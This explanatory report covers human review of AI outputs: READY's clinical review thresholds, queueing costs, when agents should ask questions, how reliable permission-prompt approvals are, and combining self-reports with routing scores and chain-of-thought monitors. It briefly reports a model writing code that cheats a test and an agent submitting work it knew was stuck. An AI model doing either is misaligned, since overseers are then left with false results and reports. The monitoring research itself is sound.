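The model was confident about the last errors, so the reviewer has to read many correct answers to find each one. Real signals can do worse than this curve because they give some errors the highest possible score.

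### What READY tested

In September 2026, researchers at Scale AI published READY, a procedure for deciding how much human review an AI agent needs before a business can rely on it. They tested it on 16 agent systems, each consisting of a model and the software that runs it. The 750 test cases came from *CliniCARE-Bench* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark built on anonymised hospital records. In a typical case, the agent must determine whether a patient in intensive care developed acute kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. It searches the record, applies the clinical standard and answers yes, no, not enough data, or medically ambiguous. It also states its confidence, which READY uses to decide which answers go to a human reviewer.

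The researchers used a random half of the cases to choose each system's threshold, picking the one that needed the least review while keeping the estimated *R* at least five percentage points above the target. They then applied that threshold unchanged to the other 375 cases. A system qualified only if the 95% lower bound on *R* reached the target.

The table shows seven of the systems at a target of 76%. The first two columns of figures come from the half used to choose the threshold, and the others from the test half.

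| System | Accuracy without review | AUROC of confidence | Review rate | Estimated *R* | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 75.7% | 0.680 | 22.4% | 83.9% | 80.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 72.5% | 0.681 | 29.6% | 85.6% | 82.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.8% | 0.601 | 39.2% | 82.8% | 79.7% |
| MiniMax-M3 | 66.4% | 0.676 | 33.9% | 80.9% | 77.7% |
| Qwen-3.7-Plus | 66.4% | 0.711 | 61.9% | 87.4% | 85.1% |
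| GLM-5.2 | 75.7% | 0.652 | 10.9% | 76.2% | 72.5% |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 70.9% | 0.563 | 100% | 90.0% | 90.0% |

Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.4 were almost equally accurate, but GPT-5.4 needed a third more review because its confidence was worse at separating right verdicts from wrong ones. At a target of 80%, the gap was wider: Sonnet 5 needed review on 41.6% of cases and GPT-5.4 on 59.2%. The researchers chose this pair from the first half of the cases to show such a contrast, and with 375 cases, chance could have a large effect on the results. Their breakdown of the test half implies accuracies of about 75% for Sonnet 5 and 69% for GPT-5.4, so the similarity in accuracy was partly luck.

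A model that ranks its verdicts better can still need more review to meet the same target. Qwen-3.7-Plus ranked its verdicts better than MiniMax-M3 but needed almost twice as much review, because its confidence took only certain values and the nearest usable threshold was far stricter than necessary. Gemini-3.1-Pro stated only five levels of confidence, and none of them worked as a threshold that met the target without sending every case to a person.

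The researchers also tried a cruder rule that sent every "not enough data" or "ambiguous" verdict to review, whatever the agent's confidence. They expected it to waste effort, but across 31 targets it needed slightly less review on average (48.9% against 53.0%). Those verdicts were right only about half the time, so the type of verdict was useful for deciding what to review.

### Why so much review buys so few points

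Sending 29.6% of cases to a clinician raised Sonnet 5's reliability from 72.5% to an estimated 85.6%. The target it had to prove it could reach was 76%, and some of the review was needed to provide a margin of safety in that proof. Without the extra five points, only 46% of the thresholds across all systems and targets would have qualified, compared with 95% with them. GLM-5.2, for example, had an estimate just above the target but a lower bound well below it.

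In hindsight, Sonnet 5 could have reached an estimated 80% on the test half with 12.0% review, and GPT-5.4 with 29.3%. An operator can't know these review rates in advance, so has to do some review that later turns out to have been unnecessary.

The other reason is that many of the reviewed verdicts were already right. The gain from review is

gain in *R* = (1 − *c*) × (*h* − accuracy of the routed cases before review)

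For both Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.4, the published figures imply that about 55% of the routed verdicts were right before review. READY assumes that 90% are right afterwards, so 100 reviews add about 35 right verdicts. For Sonnet 5, reviewing 29.6% of cases therefore raises the share of right verdicts by about 10 points, from 75% to 85.6% on the test half. If a clinician's review cost $50, each additional right verdict would cost about $140.

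A stricter definition of success requires even more review. Chatrath and colleagues also recorded whether an agent had reached its verdict by a forbidden shortcut. When READY counted verdicts reached this way as failures, even if they were correct, the average review rate across the 31 targets rose from 53.0% to 69.8%.

### How good the reviewer has to be

No clinician reviewed the routed cases, so the 90% success rate for review is an assumption, like the reviewers' accuracy in Pinocchio's savings estimates. Because review was assumed to be right 90% of the time and the agents' accepted verdicts were never more than 90% right at any threshold, no amount of review could raise *R* above 90%. Every system needed more than 90% of its cases reviewed to meet a target of 85%.

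To show how much depends on the assumption, READY reports a break-even reviewer accuracy, the lowest *h* at which a system would still qualify with the same threshold:

break-even *h* = (target − *c* × lower bound on *a*) / (1 − *c*)

For Sonnet 5, coverage is 70.4% and the lower bound on accepted accuracy is about 79.5%, so the break-even reviewer accuracy is (0.76 − 0.704 × 0.795) / 0.296, or about 68%. The break-even for GPT-5.4 is 80.5%. GLM-5.2 has no break-even because it accepts 89% of cases, and even a perfect reviewer of the other 11% could not raise the lower bound on its overall accuracy to 76%.

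These figures are harder for a clinician to reach than they seem, because a reviewer who approved every routed verdict without reading it would be right only about 55% of the time. To break even without changing any right verdicts to wrong ones, the reviewer would have to correct about 29% of Sonnet 5's wrong verdicts, or 56% of GPT-5.4's. In the Serengeti experiment, people were far less accurate on deferred images than volunteers had been on ordinary ones. The drop may be smaller for clinicians reading patient records, but their accuracy on the hardest cases needs to be measured rather than assumed to be 90%.

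When the researchers assumed 80% reviewer accuracy instead and chose the thresholds again, nine of the 16 systems could reach 76% only by sending every case to a person. GPT-5.4's review rate rose to 68.8% under this assumption and fell to 27.2% with a perfect reviewer.

The agents' accuracy is somewhat uncertain because several models produced the reference verdicts and clinicians checked only a subset. An agent that shares a mistake with those models may get credit for it. Scale AI also has a commercial interest in the result, since it sells training data and model evaluation and would benefit if businesses adopted a formal procedure for qualifying agents. The paper reports findings that went against its authors' expectations, such as the success of the cruder rule, but no independent group has repeated the test yet.

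### Queues and the price of delay

The cost formula charges the same amount for every review. In practice, routed cases are harder than average and probably take longer, and each one also delays the cases behind it. Suppose a reviewer can finish 10 cases an hour. In the simplest queueing model, where arrivals and review times vary at random, the average time from arrival to decision is

1 / (10 − arrivals per hour) hours

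When eight cases arrive an hour, each takes 30 minutes on average. At 9.5 an hour, each takes two hours, so 19% more work makes the average time four times as long. If arrivals stay at 9.5 and harder cases slow the reviewer to 9.6 an hour, the average rises to 10 hours. If cases arrive as fast as the reviewer can handle them, or faster, the queue grows without limit.

The harm from delaying review depends on what happens in the meantime. On a social network, a harmful post stays visible until someone removes it. *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation* (Lykouris and Weng, 2024) assigns each post a cost for every period it stays up. The cost is positive for a harmful post and negative for a harmless one. Platforms often set two fixed thresholds on expected cost. They remove posts above the higher threshold, keep posts below the lower one and review the rest.

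Choosing the posts closest to the borderline can send reviewers the wrong ones. Suppose half the posts in one group do 1 unit of harm per period if kept up, and the other half do 1 unit of good. Their average harm is 0, so they look borderline, and reviewing one gains 0.5 units per period on average, whether the system would otherwise keep or remove it. In a second group, 20% do 10 units of harm and 80% do 1 unit of good. Their average net harm is 1.2, so the system removes them all, but reviewing one would gain 0.8 units on average because the harmless posts would stay up. Reviewers should look at the second group first, even though the first is closer to the borderline.

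Fixed thresholds also don't account for how busy the reviewers are. Under Lykouris and Weng's rule, the system sends a post to review only if the weighted expected saving exceeds a penalty for delay, which is based on how many similar posts are waiting. They prove that relying on the model alone, or on people alone, can cause extra losses that grow in proportion to how long posts stay relevant, while under their rule these losses grow at most with the square root of that time.

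In October 2026, researchers at KTH Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm applied a similar idea to language models in *To Defer or Not to Defer?*. Their rule is a version of Chow's rule in which the cost of review rises with the queue. The system defers an answer when

cost of an error × chance the answer is wrong > review cost + extra waiting cost

The extra waiting cost includes the delay that the new case causes to later ones. In their main experiments, an error cost 1, a review cost 0.25, and each waiting case cost 0.03 per round. One question arrived each round, and the experts had a 35% chance of finishing a case. If waiting were free, the system would defer any answer with less than a 75% chance of being right. The paper's formulas imply much lower thresholds once waiting has a cost:

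| Cases already waiting | Highest accuracy at which the system still defers |
|---|---|
| 0 | 69% |
| 1 | 61% |
| 3 | 44% |
| 7 | 9% |

With seven cases waiting, the system would release an answer that was probably wrong, because the penalty for adding it to the queue would be larger than the penalty for the likely error. An operator who finds this unacceptable has to hire more reviewers or raise the penalty for errors.

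The system also has to estimate how accurate the model is at each confidence level, but it gets feedback only on answers it defers to an expert. If the first few answers at some level happen to be right, the system may start accepting all answers at that level and never detect that most are wrong. The KTH method avoids this by using a cautious lower estimate of accuracy at each level. It initially treats every level as unreliable, so it tends to defer answers and gets the feedback it needs.

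The researchers tested the method with two small Qwen models on two sets of math problems and one set of medical questions. They measured confidence as the share of 20 sampled answers that agreed. They also measured each method's extra cost compared with a policy that knew the true accuracies from the start. Over 100,000 questions, a less cautious version of their method had the lowest extra cost in all six combinations of model and dataset.

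Treating the agreement score as the probability that an answer was right worked fairly well on mathematics. On the medical questions, it led to 20 to 65 times as much extra cost as the best method, because even unanimous answers were right only 79% of the time for one model and 68% for the other. Methods that ignored the queue generally did much worse when cases could pile up. When the experts always finished before the next question arrived, taking the queue into account made no difference.

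These tests used simulated experts who were always right and took no longer on hard cases than on easy ones. Deferring to real reviewers would be less valuable because they make mistakes and slow down on hard cases, so the best thresholds would probably be even lower.

### If output grows tenfold

If the model in the earlier example produces 10,000 answers instead of 1,000 and the reviewer still has time for only 200, the review rate falls from 20% to 2%. On the invented curve above, the 200 most doubtful answers would contain about 103 errors, and the other 897 errors would go unreviewed.

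| | Escaped errors | Undetected errors | Final error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 answers | 30 | 46 | 4.6% |
| 10,000 answers, same signal | about 897 | about 919 | 9.2% |
| 10,000 answers, perfect signal | 800 | 840 | 8.4% |
| 10,000 answers, same signal, half the model's error rate | about 448 | about 461 | 4.6% |

Undetected errors grow twentyfold while output grows only tenfold. A better signal can't prevent this, because the model makes 1,000 errors and the reviewer can check only 200 answers. A perfect signal would lower the final error rate only from 9.2% to 8.4%. To keep the final rate at 4.6%, the model would have to make about half as many errors per answer, or, with a perfect signal, cut its error rate before review from 10% to 6.2%.

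Some systems already work with far fewer reviewers than this. Lykouris and Weng cite Facebook's figures of 60 billion posts a month and about 15,000 reviewers in spring 2023. If each reviewer checked one post a minute for 160 hours a month, together they would check about 0.24% of posts.

A better signal can make up for growth in output only when there are fewer errors than reviews. Suppose the model gets 1% of its answers wrong and a reviewer checks 200 answers. With 1,000 answers, there are 10 errors, and a signal like the earlier one puts seven of them among the 200. With 10,000 answers, there are 100 errors, and the signal has to put 70 of them among the 200 to catch the same share. If the scores of right and wrong answers follow bell curves of equal width, the AUROC has to rise from about 0.84 to 0.97. The agents in READY had AUROCs between 0.56 and 0.71.

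## When an agent should stop and ask during a long task

The tests described so far mostly score one finished answer at a time. An agent working on a long task takes a sequence of actions, each of which depends on earlier ones. If an agent preparing an expense claim mistakes Canadian dollars for US dollars on a receipt at step 5, the total, the claim form and the payment will all be wrong.

Asking a question also changes the agent's later steps. If one run asks at step 12 which exchange rate to use and another guesses, the log of one can't show how the other would have gone. With READY, researchers could test new thresholds on stored verdicts because sending a verdict to a clinician doesn't change it. To test a new rule for asking questions mid-task, they have to run the agent again with a person or program to answer its questions.

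The person's task depends on why the agent stops. If it needs information, such as the company's exchange rate, the person only has to know the answer. If it asks for approval to send the payment, the person has to judge whether the action is safe and wanted. If it submits the finished claim for review, the person has to find any mistakes in it.

### Where checks should fall

If each step has a 99% chance of being right and errors are independent, a 100-step task has about a 37% chance (0.99¹⁰⁰) of being free of errors. At 99.9% per step, the chance is about 90%. Real errors tend to cluster in difficult tasks, which leaves more of the other tasks error-free. Agents also fix some of their own mistakes, for instance when a software test fails.

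Suppose a person checks the work every *k* steps and catches every error, and the agent redoes any stretch that contains one. The agent then runs an average of 100/0.99ᵏ steps to finish the task. In the table, each check counts as five steps.

| Check after every | Steps run | Checks | Total cost, in steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 step | 101 | 101 | 606 |
| 10 steps | 111 | 11 | 166 |
| 20 steps | 122 | 6 | 153 |
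| 50 steps | 165 | 3 | 182 |
| 100 steps | 273 | 3 | 287 |

The most efficient interval between checks is roughly √(c/p) steps, where c is the effort of a check, measured in steps, and p is the error rate per step. If a check takes as much effort as 5 steps and the error rate is 1%, the interval is about 22 steps. An agent with a quarter of that error rate could go about twice as long between checks.

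Checking at regular intervals makes sense only for mistakes that the agent can undo. A payment may be impossible to recall, so the check has to come before it, even if no regular check is due. Checking the plan before work starts is also worthwhile, because a mistake there affects every later step.

### Whether agents notice what they don't know

A well-timed question can prevent an error that a later check would otherwise have to find. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, by Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues at Scale AI (2026), tested whether agents ask such questions. The researchers put three to five gaps in each of 150 software tasks and 150 database queries, for a total of 1,131. In 42% of the gaps, a necessary fact was missing, such as what counts as quick in a query about "quick pit stops". Another 36% were ambiguous requests, and 22% were contradictions.

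The agent could ask questions of a simulated colleague, played by a language model. If a question addressed a gap, the model gave the stored answer. Otherwise, it replied that the question was irrelevant. In the table, a pass means that at least one of three attempts succeeded.

| Model and task | Passed with full information | Passed when it had to ask | Gaps it asked about | Needless questions |
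|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex, database | 86.0% | 5.3% | 14.0% | 44.7% |
| GPT-5.4, database | 86.0% | 17.3% | 22.7% | 45.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, database | 88.7% | 35.3% | 59.2% | 64.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, database | 90.7% | 39.3% | 61.2% | 45.7% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex, software | 67.3% | 2.0% | 23.5% | 43.5% |
| GPT-5.4, software | 67.3% | 1.3% | 27.0% | 47.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, software | 84.7% | 5.3% | 36.2% | 52.5% |
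| Claude Opus 4.6, software | 69.1% | 9.4% | 34.6% | 73.7% |

Pass rates fell so much partly because the agent had to resolve every gap to pass a task. If it has a 61% chance of finding each gap, independently of the others, it finds all four gaps in a task only 14% of the time.

Most gaps also became apparent only after the agent had started work. When Claude Opus 4.6 could read the database request but not explore the database, the share of gaps it asked about fell from 61% to 11%. A system that screens requests before the agent starts would therefore miss most gaps.

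The GPT models usually acted on a wrong assumption without noticing what they didn't know, while Claude often did notice. In 45% of one class of its failures on database tasks, Claude acknowledged in its reasoning that it was stuck but submitted the work anyway. Better detection of uncertainty would not fix these failures unless the agent also learned to act on that uncertainty.

Trinh and colleagues then trained a smaller model, Qwen3 32B, to ask better questions. The reward was 0.3 for a question that addressed a gap, and the penalty was 0.1 for an irrelevant or repeated one. The model also received a final reward based on the share of gaps it had found. Under the per-question reward alone, a question is worth asking if it has more than a 25% chance of being useful. Training improved both the questions and the pass rate. Training on database tasks improved the questions on software tasks,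 and vice versa. Each test set had only 30 tasks.

Newer models do much better. On Scale Labs' leaderboard, Muse Wonder 1.0 scores 79.7 and GPT-6 Astra 65.3, while the best model in the original test passed 39.3% of the database tasks, though the scores may not measure quite the same thing as that pass rate. Because every task in the benchmark contains gaps, the benchmark can't measure how often an agent would interrupt someone over a complete request.

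### When a question is worth asking

An agent that rarely asks may not need help. In *Who Takes the Lead?* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a model and a person each controlled a figure in a maze, and the model chose which figure moved. Three capable models gave the person about 80% of first moves when the person's route was shorter, and almost none otherwise. A weak model involved the person about equally often regardless of who had the shorter route. The maze was tiny, and four of the researchers played the human part, but the test shows why the number of questions an agent asks is a poor measure of its judgement.

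Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Decision Support for AI Agents*, apply the idea behind learning to defer to agents, so the decision depends on whether help would improve the result rather than on how unsure the agent is. They define the missed-support error as

P(agent acts alone | help would have improved the result)

For any limit on this error, an agent provably makes the fewest requests if it asks for help whenever the chance that help would improve the result exceeds a threshold.

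As in the KTH study of queues, the agent gets feedback only when it asks, so the method also has it ask in a small random share of cases below the threshold. Suppose the limit on missed cases in which help matters is 10%, the random share is 10%, and the setting that controls the speed of adjustment is 0.015. The threshold falls by 0.12 each time a random question helps, so the agent asks more, and rises by 0.0015 each time a question asked above the threshold helps. These changes balance when the agent misses 10% of the cases in which help matters.

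The method's guarantee is loose. With these settings and 95% confidence, it allows the error to exceed the limit by up to 74 percentage points after 1,000 cases in which help mattered, and by up to 6 points after 100,000. In the experiments, however, the error settled close to the limit.

Kiyani and colleagues compared the method with letting the agent decide for itself when to ask, using three older models on medical diagnosis, questions about tables, household robot plans and mathematics. At the same rate of missed support, the method asked for help less often than the agent did in all 12 combinations of model and task when it used a score learned from the content of the request. Using the model's own confidence as the score was unreliable and sometimes led to more requests for help than the agent made by itself. The help came from stored information, tools or a stronger model rather than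 real people. Each case also involved a single decision, so the tests don't show how the method would handle a long task in which one answer affects the next question.

### Waiting for more evidence

Sometimes the missing information will arrive without the agent asking for it. In *DoC*, Ge, Cortez and Alemzadeh (2026) trained a small model to follow the conversation between an emergency crew and a patient. After every two utterances, the model either names a diagnosis or waits.

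The training conversations included a final diagnosis but didn't mark when it had become clear. The researchers estimated this as the earliest point, after the opening exchanges, from which a model got the diagnosis right in at least six of eight samples through to the end. They then rewarded the model for committing early, being right the first time and staying right. A correct first diagnosis scored 1, a wrong one scored −4.5, and never naming one scored −1.5. On those three scores alone, naming a diagnosis is better on average than never naming one if it has more than about a 55% chance of being right.

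In a test on 60 simulated emergencies, a clinician certified as an emergency medical technician read the transcripts in the same instalments as the model.

| | Model | Clinician |
|---|---|---|
| First diagnosis correct | 75.0% | 68.3% |
| Average point of first diagnosis | 22.0% of the way through | 19.2% of the way through |
| Correct after the whole conversation | 80.0% | 90.0% |

The model got four more first diagnoses right than the clinician did. Waiting for the rest of the conversation added three correct diagnoses for the model and 13 for the clinician. Claude Opus 5, which had no special training for the task, did not benefit from the extra evidence, averaging 82.8% on first diagnoses and 80.0% after the whole conversation.

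The clinician also reviewed the model's sequence of outputs for each conversation, knowing the reference diagnosis, and rated 35 helpful, 5 neutral and 20 harmful. Wrong diagnoses accounted for 11 of the 25 neutral or harmful ratings. The other 14 concerned bad timing, failure to commit or later changes of diagnosis, which a measure of final accuracy can miss. With only one clinician and no live use, the study can't establish whether such a model would improve care. The model also can't ask questions, so it can't obtain a fact that nobody mentions.

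### Whether approving a prompt counts as checking

Coding agents provide the best data on how people respond when an agent stops. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that on the most complex tasks, the company's coding agent, Claude Code, asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than users interrupted it. Of its stops, 35% were to offer a choice of approaches, 13% to clarify a vague request and 11% to get approval. A model assigned these categories, and Anthropic cautions that some stops may have been unnecessary or badly timed.

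Users approve fewer individual actions as they gain experience. New users let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of their sessions, and users who had completed 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users, so many of them seem to have moved from approving each action to watching and stepping in.

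Users who receive permission prompts almost always accept them. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives a rate of 93%, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives 97%. A careful user would also approve 97% of commands if 97% were harmless, so these rates don't prove carelessness. To find out whether people were checking the commands, Anthropic had a research vendor recruit 1,053 paid testers and replace one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command.

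Only 143 of 1,053 testers (13.6%) rejected a command that should have been blocked. The rejection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An automated check, which Claude Code now uses by default on most plans, blocked 937 of the same commands (89.0%). The testers caught only six of the 116 commands that the check missed, so using both would have raised the share blocked only to 89.6%.

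If users approve 97% of harmless commands and 86.4% of dangerous ones, an approval lowers the odds that a command is dangerous by only 11%. After 50 prompts, an approval lowers the odds by about 2%. An earlier version of the automated check let through 99.6% of harmless actions and 17% of 52 real actions that had gone beyond what the user wanted, so a pass lowered the odds by about 83%. Near-automatic approval gives users a chance to object, but it is too weak for an operator to treat the approved commands as verified.

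The testers may have been less careful than ordinary users, since they were not working on their own projects and automation bias is stronger when mistakes have no consequences. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in agents that need fewer interruptions. The software developer Simon Willison accepts that constant approval requests don't keep people safe, but in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) he points out that the automated check still missed 11% of the commands and asks for more independent confirmation. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems.

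People seem to review larger decisions more carefully. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Some of those rejections may reflect a change of mind rather than a mistake in the plan, but they show that users will say no when a prompt gives them a real choice. Users also see a plan before the work begins, when mistakes are easiest to correct.

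## What self-reports and routing catch together

Using self-reports and routing together should leave fewer undetected errors than using either alone if three premises hold: self-reports miss mistakes that the model has not noticed, some of those mistakes still get a low routing score, and a checker can correct at least some of the outputs that go to review.

The receipts from the earlier example show which errors each method could catch.

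| Error | Self-report | Routing signal |
|---|---|---|
| The model skips ten receipts and calls the total complete | Likely to catch it | May well miss it |
| It finds two exchange rates and picks one | Likely to catch it | May catch it |
| It misreads a digit, with a probability of 60% | Misses it | Likely to catch it |
| It misreads a digit, with a probability of 99% | Misses it | Misses it |

No published study appears to measure the combination directly, by using both confessions and a routing signal to choose what a person reviews and then counting the remaining errors. The evidence comes from tests of single premises and of similar pairs of signals, such as stated confidence and token probabilities.

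### Whether both methods miss the same errors

*How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to measuring the overlap. The researchers asked Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, 7,227 trivia questions and then had it re-check each answer, a simple form of self-report. The model confirmed 98% of its right answers but also 68% of its wrong ones, so it caught only about a third of its errors. The paper's figures imply that it accepted only about 31% of the plausible wrong answers it was shown but had not given.

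Token probability helped separate right answers from wrong ones (AUROC 0.76), but it did not predict which of its wrong answers the model would reject (AUROC 0.481, about chance). The errors that the self-check missed were therefore about as likely to have a low token probability as the errors it caught. The case for using both methods depends on this.

Stated confidence overlapped much more with the self-check. It predicted which wrong answers the model would reject, with an AUROC of 0.737, because the model tended to endorse errors it had been confident about. A probe that read the model's internal activity just after the answer reached 0.958. But Kumaran and colleagues trained that probe to predict the model's own verdict, so using it for routing would mostly duplicate the self-check. A probe trained to predict whether answers are right would complement the self-check better.

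These figures allow a rough estimate of what the self-check adds. Gemma got 245 of every 1,000 questions wrong. Suppose the operator sets a threshold on token probability that sends half of those errors to review. If the scores of right and wrong answers follow bell curves of equal width, this takes about 242 reviews. Also reviewing the other answers that the self-check rejects takes about 52 more reviews and finds about 39 more errors. Raising the threshold to send 52 more answers instead would find only about 17 more. The estimate assumes that token probability and the self-check are independent, which an AUROC near 0.5 suggests but doesn't prove.

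Self-reports on long tasks may behave differently from those on short trivia answers. OpenAI traced most failed confessions to ambiguous instructions or unnoticed mistakes. A model that misinterprets an instruction may carry out the wrong task with high token probabilities and do the same every time, so self-reports and routing would both miss the error for the same reason. But self-reports can catch deliberate shortcuts that routing misses, because a model may write code that cheats a test without any sign of uncertainty, then admit to it when asked.

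The third premise depends on who makes the correction. When the researchers asked Gemma for a second answer, it changed 97% of the wrong answers it had rejected, but only about a third of the changed answers were right. Overall accuracy rose from 75.5% to 79.2%. *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026) reports that models correcting their own work mostly broke more answers than they fixed unless a confidence safeguard limited the changes. A flagged answer should therefore normally go to a different checker. A confession can help that checker by pointing to the fault, but it may also draw attention away from other faults in the same answer.

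### The overlap on 1,000 answers

In the earlier example, 100 of 1,000 answers are wrong, and routing sends 200 answers to review, which catches 70 of the errors and misses 30. Suppose self-reports flag 60 of the 100 errors. If the two methods miss errors independently, self-reports also miss 40% of routing's 30, so 12 errors escape both. Without independence, the number could be anywhere from 0, if self-reports catch all 30, to 30, if they catch none of them.

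Self-reports also raise false alarms. Suppose they flag 5% of the 900 right answers, or 45. If the two methods are independent among right answers too, the 1,000 answers divide as follows.

| Flagged by | Wrong | Right | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 42 | 7 | 86% |
| Self-report only | 18 | 38 | 32% |
| Routing only | 28 | 123 | 19% |
| Neither | 12 | 732 | 1.6% |

Reviewing every answer that either method flags takes 256 reviews, 56 more than routing alone. The 56 extra answers include 18 errors. The next table assumes the same reviewer as before, who corrects 80% of wrong answers and makes about 1.5% of right ones wrong. The second row uses the invented risk–coverage curve from the discussion of review costs.

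| What the reviewer checks | Reviews | Escaped | Undetected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routing only | 200 | 30 | 46 |
| Routing only, stricter threshold | 256 | about 20 | about 39 |
| Either flag, no shared misses | 268 | 0 | about 23 |
| Either flag, independent misses | 256 | 12 | about 32 |
| Either flag, 30 shared misses | 238 | 30 | about 47 |

If the two methods miss errors independently, undetected errors fall from 46 to 32, but about half of that reduction comes just from doing more reviews. On this curve, the self-reports justify the extra reviews only if both methods miss fewer than about 22 of the same errors. Otherwise the operator would do better to ignore the self-reports and set a stricter threshold.

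False alarms matter just as much. If self-reports flagged 15% of right answers instead of 5%, they would add nothing over a stricter threshold, even if self-reports and routing missed errors independently. An operator therefore can't improve the scheme just by telling the model to report more. *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* describes the same trade-off in self-checks, where those that catch more wrong answers also tend to reject more right ones.

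To measure the overlap in its own work, an operator needs a labelled sample that includes answers neither method flagged.

### Ways to combine the two

The simplest design is to review whatever either method flags. Reviewing only what both flag takes 49 reviews in the example and finds 42 errors, but misses 58. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) paired a detector that reads a model's internal features with a hand-written grammar rule, and requiring both to fire removed every false alarm. The paper concludes that requiring both helps when two monitors raise false alarms on different cases, and accepting either helps when they miss different errors.

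A third design feeds the self-report into the routing score. If the two are independent once one knows whether the answer is right, then

odds of error after the report = odds before × P(report | wrong) / P(report | right)

In the example, a reported error multiplies the odds that an answer is wrong by 0.60/0.05, or 12, and a clean report multiplies them by 0.40/0.95, or 0.42. Suppose the routing score gives one answer a 3% chance of being wrong and another a 10% chance. If the model reports an error in the first and none in the second, the chances become 27% and 4.5%. With the earlier review cut-off of 6.25%, the first now goes to review and the second no longer does. Under the "either" rule, a clean report could never remove the second answer from review.

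Tests of such combined scores have mostly used stated confidence in place of a full self-report. Del, Kängsepp and colleagues (2026), in *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models*, tested three open reasoning models on 17 sets of questions. They averaged each model's stated confidence with the agreement among its samples. The table shows the AUROC of each score.

| Score | Mathematics | Other sciences | Humanities |
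|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence, one sample | 0.713 | 0.738 | 0.685 |
| Stated confidence, eight samples | 0.814 | 0.783 | 0.726 |
| Agreement, eight samples | 0.794 | 0.755 | 0.713 |
| Both, two samples | 0.842 | 0.802 | 0.749 |

Two samples with both signals beat eight samples with either signal alone, so the signals must contain different information. *Confidence Estimation in Automatic Short Answer Grading with LLMs* (2026) also found that combined scores ranked a model's grades better than any single signal did.

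Agents gave a different result. In *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, Mehta (2026) ran three agents five times each on 100 questions that required looking up several facts. Agreement between runs predicted failure with AUROCs of 0.651 to 0.739, and adding stated confidence lowered all three figures slightly. Stated confidence had AUROCs of only 0.481 to 0.547, close to chance, so it had little to add even though it was only weakly correlated with agreement. The 100 questions also provided little data for learning how to weight the two signals.

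Asking a model about rival answers can make its stated confidence more informative. DiNCo, a method described in *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models* (2026), adjusts the confidence in an answer by the confidence the model gives to incompatible alternatives, then combines the result with agreement. If a model would claim 90% confidence in each of three incompatible answers, each answer gets a low score.

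The last design sends an answer to review when self-reports and routing disagree about it. *Supporting Human Raters with the Detection of Harmful Content* (2024) proposes a similar rule, in which a model and a person rate the same post and more people review it if they disagree and the model is confident enough. Applying this to self-reports and routing would send 207 of the 1,000 answers to review, 46 of them wrong. The 42 errors that both methods flag would not be among them, so the system must also withhold every answer with both flags. Since 86% of those answers are wrong, a person should probably decide these cases without seeing the model's answer. In the Serengeti experiment, showing people the model's answers did more harm than good when more than about 37% of them were wrong.

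### A combined score in content moderation

*LLM Performance Predictors* (Bachar, Levi and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at Zefr, the Technion and Reichman University, is the most practical test of a combined score. Models decided whether posts broke a moderation rule. They could answer yes, no, "inconclusive evidence" or "inconclusive definition", and they also stated their confidence. The two inconclusive answers are close to the uncertainty list in a confession, since they show the operator whether the post lacks context or the rule is unclear.

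A small trained classifier combined these reports with the token probabilities to estimate whether the decision was right. The researchers tested seven models on 1,680 English texts and nine on 1,500 videos in 12 languages. On the texts, the combined score usually sent fewer cases to review than token probabilities alone. For GPT-4o mini, reviews fell from 331 to 148, and the AUROC rose from 0.836 to 0.935.

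The researchers then removed one group of signals at a time. Removing the token probabilities usually raised costs the most. Stated confidence contained some information the probabilities lacked, since removing it raised costs by roughly 5% to 15%. The "inconclusive" answers also helped, most visibly with two of the Gemini models.

The size of that saving is doubtful, because the cost formula seems to count the benefit of each caught error twice. It leaves out the loss that review prevents, then also subtracts that loss from the total. For GPT-4o mini, the paper reports a total cost of $38, but its other figures imply that the 148 reviews alone cost about $80. Counting each review and each escaped error once gives a total of about $123 for the combined score. That is far less than the roughly $219 for the best rule based on token probabilities, but only about $4 less than the cost of accepting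 every decision without review.

This is partly because a review in the study costs about 64% as much as an error, so review is worthwhile only when a decision is more likely wrong than right. Where errors cost far more than reviews, the results could be quite different. Bachar and colleagues also assume that reviewers catch every error they see, and the models date from 2025 or earlier. For several models, the combined score ranked decisions on the videos worse than token probabilities did.

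The confidence signal is also more useful for some models than for others. *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation* (2026) found that one model's confidence was a reliable guide to which decisions needed no review, while another's was a much weaker one.

### Showing a monitor the confession

OpenAI has tested confessions alongside evidence from the chain of thought, which is the reasoning a model writes before its answer. A second model, called a monitor, reads this reasoning and judges how the first model behaved. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) introduces a set of tests for such monitors and reports that reading the reasoning can work far better than reading only actions and outputs.

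Barak and colleagues used these tests to measure how well the monitor did when it received the confession as well as the chain of thought, or instead of it. In many cases a monitor with confessions did worse than one with the chain of thought, but in some cases confessions improved the monitor's score. The researchers published the results as plots and call them a first attempt.

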